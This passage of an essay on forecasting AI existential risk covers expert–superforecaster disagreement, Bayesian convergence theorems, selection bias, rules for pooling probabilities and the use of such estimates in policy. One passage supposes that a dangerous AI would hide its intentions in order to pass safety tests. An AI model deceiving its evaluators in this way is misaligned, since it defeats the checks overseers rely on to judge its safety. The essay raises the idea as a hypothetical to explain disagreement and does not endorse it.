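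*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and financial rewards for persuasion. Poor discussion may be part of the reason. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning (quoted in Scott Alexander, *The Extinction Tournament*, 2023). Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting so long for replies that they forgot their own reasoning. According to a third comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

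Better discussion doesn't seem to be enough, though, since the sceptics and worried participants in the institute's later eight-week project hardly converged either. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought them together.

The two groups disagreed about more than whether powerful AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The question with this assumption didn't specify the cause of extinction.

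People who work on preventing such catastrophes give even higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and none was below 5%. The question covered any cause and included disempowerment, so the 25% isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

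### Why shared evidence should bring people together

If probabilities are personal, we need some reason to expect people to agree. Two engineers whose forecasts start far apart end up with similar ones after testing enough valves from the same batch, and Savage gave a more general result in 1954. Suppose two people consider the same hypotheses, give each a probability above zero, and agree on how probable each hypothesis makes any observation. If the observations are independent given the hypothesis, and the hypotheses make different predictions, both people will become almost certain of the true hypothesis with enough observations.

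David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger theorem in 1962. It doesn't require independent observations, and the two people can disagree about what the observations mean. Let P and Q be their probabilities for everything they might ever observe. If Q gives zero probability to every event that P considers impossible, then the second person is certain that their forecasts will merge:

sup |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| → 0 as n → ∞.

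The expression on the left is the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event A after they have seen the same n observations. If they agree completely about which events are impossible, both are certain that this difference will shrink to zero as n grows.

Neither theorem says how long agreement will take. At the end of the eight-week project, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. To update, each person multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if none is. If they agree on this ratio, every piece of evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. The worried person's odds therefore always remain 208 times the sceptic's, and their percentages converge only as both approach 0% or 100%:

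| Evidence both have seen | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming | 99.6% | 55% |
| 100,000 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming | 99.996% | 99.2% |
| 100 times as probable if none is coming | 0.25% | 0.0012% |

In the last row they agree for many practical purposes, although their estimates still differ two-hundredfold.

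The theorems require both people to see the same data, and the tournament came fairly close to this, since participants could read one another's reasons. The theorems also require a lot of data, and the lack of it is the clearest reason they don't apply to AI catastrophe. To move the sceptic from 0.12% to 55%, researchers would need the equivalent of ten independent findings, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The evidence from ordinary AI systems is much weaker than that and open to dispute.

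Alexander points out that the two groups in the tournament mostly agreed on questions with good records, such as global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. For a natural pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, the historical rate implies a probability of about 20%, which the groups lowered to 8% and 4% to allow for modern medicine. Good records can't fully explain the agreement, because the groups were also close on nuclear war, which has almost no record.

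The third condition is agreement on what is possible. A person who gives extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero will stay at zero whatever evidence they see. One participant remembered a teammate saying that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. But such people can't account for most of the disagreement, since the median sceptic gave AI catastrophe a small but nonzero probability.

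Savage's result also depends on people agreeing about what the evidence means. Suppose a powerful new AI passes every safety test. A sceptic may think a safe AI is twice as likely to pass as a dangerous one, and so halve his odds of catastrophe. A worried researcher may think a dangerous AI would hide its intentions and pass too, so her odds stay the same and are now 416 times his. Under Blackwell and Dubins' conditions, later observations would eventually show which of them understood the tests better, but if she is right, the decisive observation might be the catastrophe.

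Karger and colleagues write that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities by the rules above. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they ran less risk of being embarrassed by the facts. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits their explanation, but a coherent person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable could also make such forecasts. And two Bayesians who have already heard each other's arguments have no reason to change their probabilities when they hear them again.

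The Harvard event in March 2026 offers a rough test of that last point. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then a conversation in which a moderator raised counterarguments. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares also co-wrote, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

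We would expect this if the arguments were new to one group and familiar to the other. But the newcomers had also just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker, and some may have felt pressure to agree. The survey took place immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

### Selection and group pressure

If the disagreement doesn't come from evidence, it might come from how people end up in each group. Narayanan and Kapoor think selection pushes estimates of AI risk upwards. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who think a technology is that powerful can easily imagine it going terribly wrong. They add that giving a high number has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They also see a strong overlap between forecasters and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do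 the most good and have long worried about extinction.

Some evidence from the tournament supports them. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams says the organisers recruited some experts through the movement's online forum and that the biological experts were probably not representative of their field. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as their knowledge of AI. The strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, as we might expect if they talk mostly to each other.

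The February 2026 survey is a more extreme case of selection. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, and an organiser largely accepted this for an event about existential risk. The median at a meeting of worried people would be about 25% whether 10% or 90% of AI researchers shared their view. So the survey is informative about what the field's leaders believe but provides almost no evidence about how many other researchers agree.

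Selection can also push estimates down. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within a year or two, where it is often right to predict little change. That habit led them to greatly underestimate how fast AI's mathematical ability would improve. AI researchers who thought their own work might kill everyone would have a good reason to leave the field, and those who stay have careers and often shares to protect.

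Group pressure can also raise or lower estimates. One tournament participant, who put extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated published estimates of around 10% as the alarmist position and hadn't wanted to look crazier than that. The background material for the question listed seven earlier estimates or surveys, four of which gave 5%. This could have pulled a sceptic's answer up or a worried person's down.

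The tournament's peer scores may not be good evidence for the lower estimates. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts did give lower probabilities of catastrophe, but the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small group who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know one another.

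Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They also set these reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers first. That second argument is about who has the burden of proof and has no bearing on whether 3% is too high.

How people came to be in a group doesn't show that the group is wrong. Nearly everyone who studies earthquakes thinks earthquakes are dangerous, and some chose the subject for that reason. We trust them because they can show us records of past earthquakes. The evidence on AI gives outsiders good reason to distrust every panel's median as a measure of expert opinion, but it doesn't show how much to correct the median.

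### How to combine 20% and 0.12%

An official who can't tell which group is right may want to pool their estimates, which means combining them into one probability by a formula. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. If she takes the geometric mean of the odds instead, she gets

√(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58, or about 1.7%.

The two answers differ almost sixfold, and each rule preserves something that the other loses.

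The mean preserves the addition rule. Suppose the worried expert divides her 20% into 10% for an AI takeover and 10% for a plague that someone makes with AI's help, and the sceptic divides his 0.12% into 0.11% and 0.01%. The means for the two parts add up to the mean for the whole. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.1% and 0.3% for the parts, or 1.4% in total, but 1.7% for the whole. An official who bought and sold bets at these prices could be made to lose money whatever happened. She could avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome (takeover, plague, neither) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, but the total risk would then depend on how finely someone had divided the outcomes. Here it would be 1.5%, compared with 1.7% if takeover and plague were counted as one outcome.

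The geometric mean of the odds preserves something else, which is that new evidence has the same effect whether people pool before or after they learn it. Suppose both experts see a warning sign that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming:

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 15% | 15% |

An official who uses the mean can get the 53% either way if she also changes the weights. The sceptic gave the warning sign a lower probability than the worried expert did, so the worried expert's weight should rise from 50% to 73% after it appears. This makes sense if the official thinks one of the two has the right model of the world and she is learning which. But few organisations that publish an average also recalculate each member's weight after every piece of news.

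The rules also treat extreme opinions differently. If 99 experts say 0.1% and one says 99%, the mean is 1.1%, almost all of it due to one person, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.11%. But a single expert who says exactly 0% makes the geometric result zero, even if everyone else says 50%.

Many surveys report the median, which stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are. But the median works badly when a panel has two camps. If 51 members say 0.12% and 49 say 20%, the median is 0.12%, but replacing two sceptics with two worried members raises it to 20%.

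An official can't use coherence to choose between these rules, because it applies to one person's probabilities, and she can coherently hold either 10% or 1.7%. She also can't find a rule with all the attractive properties. In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest showed that when there are at least three possible outcomes, the only rule that keeps the advantages of both kinds of mean is to adopt one expert's opinion and ignore everyone else's.

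Any average can also be badly wrong if the experts know different things. Suppose everyone would start at 1%, and two experts make independent discoveries, each of which justifies raising 1% to 5%. Both averages give 5%, but someone who knew about both discoveries should be at about 21.5%. To detect this, an official has to ask the experts for their reasons and judge how much their evidence overlaps. She would then treat their opinions as evidence and form her own probability, as she would under de Finetti's theory anyway. The drawback is that two officials with the same reports may reach different answers.

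Pooling forecasts improves accuracy on ordinary questions. For the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. Pooling helps largely because people's separate errors cancel out, so it doesn't correct an error that most of them share.

People who read the pooled figure must then decide whether to revise their own. Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% before the tournament's results came out, and felt torn between trusting his own reasoning and deferring to so many careful people. He moved to 20–25%, joking that the participants had refused to defer to one another too. Among the compromises he considered was acting on the combined estimate but still reporting the one he had reached independently. This helps anyone who pools estimates.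 If Alexander published only his revised figure and somebody averaged it with the tournament's, they would count the tournament twice.

### May governments use such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers or companies forecasting extinction, but they don't think governments should base policy on the results. They argue from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would burden the people who use and build on them, so the government would owe those people an explanation. If the policy depends on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply part of the explanation. A forecaster who says only that they thought about it and arrived at 10% gives those people nothing to assess.

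Narayanan and Kapoor add that numbers can mislead even the people who ask for them. When Lina Khan headed the Federal Trade Commission, she put her own probability of AI catastrophe at 15% and called herself a techno-optimist. They would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

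In the 2024 interview, Karger partly agrees. He says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain the mechanisms. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago use an index of retail sales that he helps produce, because they can see how it works. But he argues that people who debate AI policy already assume the risks are big enough to matter, usually without saying how big. Published forecasts let them see where they differ. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s for similar reasons.

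Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks it is a mistake to dismiss subjective probabilities, but she has also suggested looking for ways to put them into a form that institutions will accept. Her example is a company that might go bankrupt. Investors can't calculate the probability from how often the company has gone bankrupt before, so they study the details and guess. Their guesses go into the share price, which lenders, pension funds and others take seriously.

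The comparison shows that guesses about unique events can be useful, but it is less helpful as a model for AI catastrophe because no market can reward people for judging extinction well. Juries may be a better model. A jury decides whether one person committed one crime, and in England and the United States it usually gives no reasons, yet the state may imprison people on its verdict. We accept this because the court selects jurors who have no stake in the case, both sides present evidence, and the law sets a standard of proof. So a subjective judgement can justify coercion without the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand. But a panel recruited partly through a movement worried about extinction doesn't meet the requirement that jurors have no stake, and neither does a panel of AI company employees.

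Others can also show their reasoning without offering a number. Gowers (2026) describes trying to do this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety in 2026. He says he joined because he didn't know how worried he should be, and that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

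He thinks of the debate in layers. The first layer holds people's immediate objections, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. In early 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he now places his arguments from that time in the first layer. Readers of an essay like this can find the step they reject, which they can't do with a percentage. Such an essay meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons better than a survey does, although two people can agree on every layer and still weigh the arguments differently.

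Gowers' decision to join the panel shows that people have to act before they settle on a probability. He cites Tsimerman's argument for the work that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is true if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. But the argument still depends on the size of the risk. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.12%, such a reduction would remove five sixths of it, which is a lot to expect from one research programme.

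Governments are in the same position, because allowing the release of a powerful model is as much a decision as restricting it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, and advise against restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. It would be just as reasonable to require that a policy also be worth having if the risk is high.

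An official can often avoid pooling by working out which decisions depend on the dispute. Suppose an AI catastrophe short of extinction would do $1 trillion of damage, and a safety rule would cut its probability by a tenth. The rule is worth $20 billion if that probability is 20%, and $120 million if it is 0.12%. Both camps should support the rule if it costs less than $120 million and oppose it if it costs more than $20 billion. If it costs $2 billion, the camps will disagree, and the official's decision will depend on the pooling method, because the rule is worth about $10 billion at the mean probability and $1.7 billion at the geometric mean of the odds.

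The tournament's participants agreed on more decisions than their probabilities would suggest. The organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share both times. They disagreed when the organisers asked them, after the tournament, how they would divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on any of these threats. The experts still gave AI the largest share, but the superforecasters gave more to preventing nuclear war.
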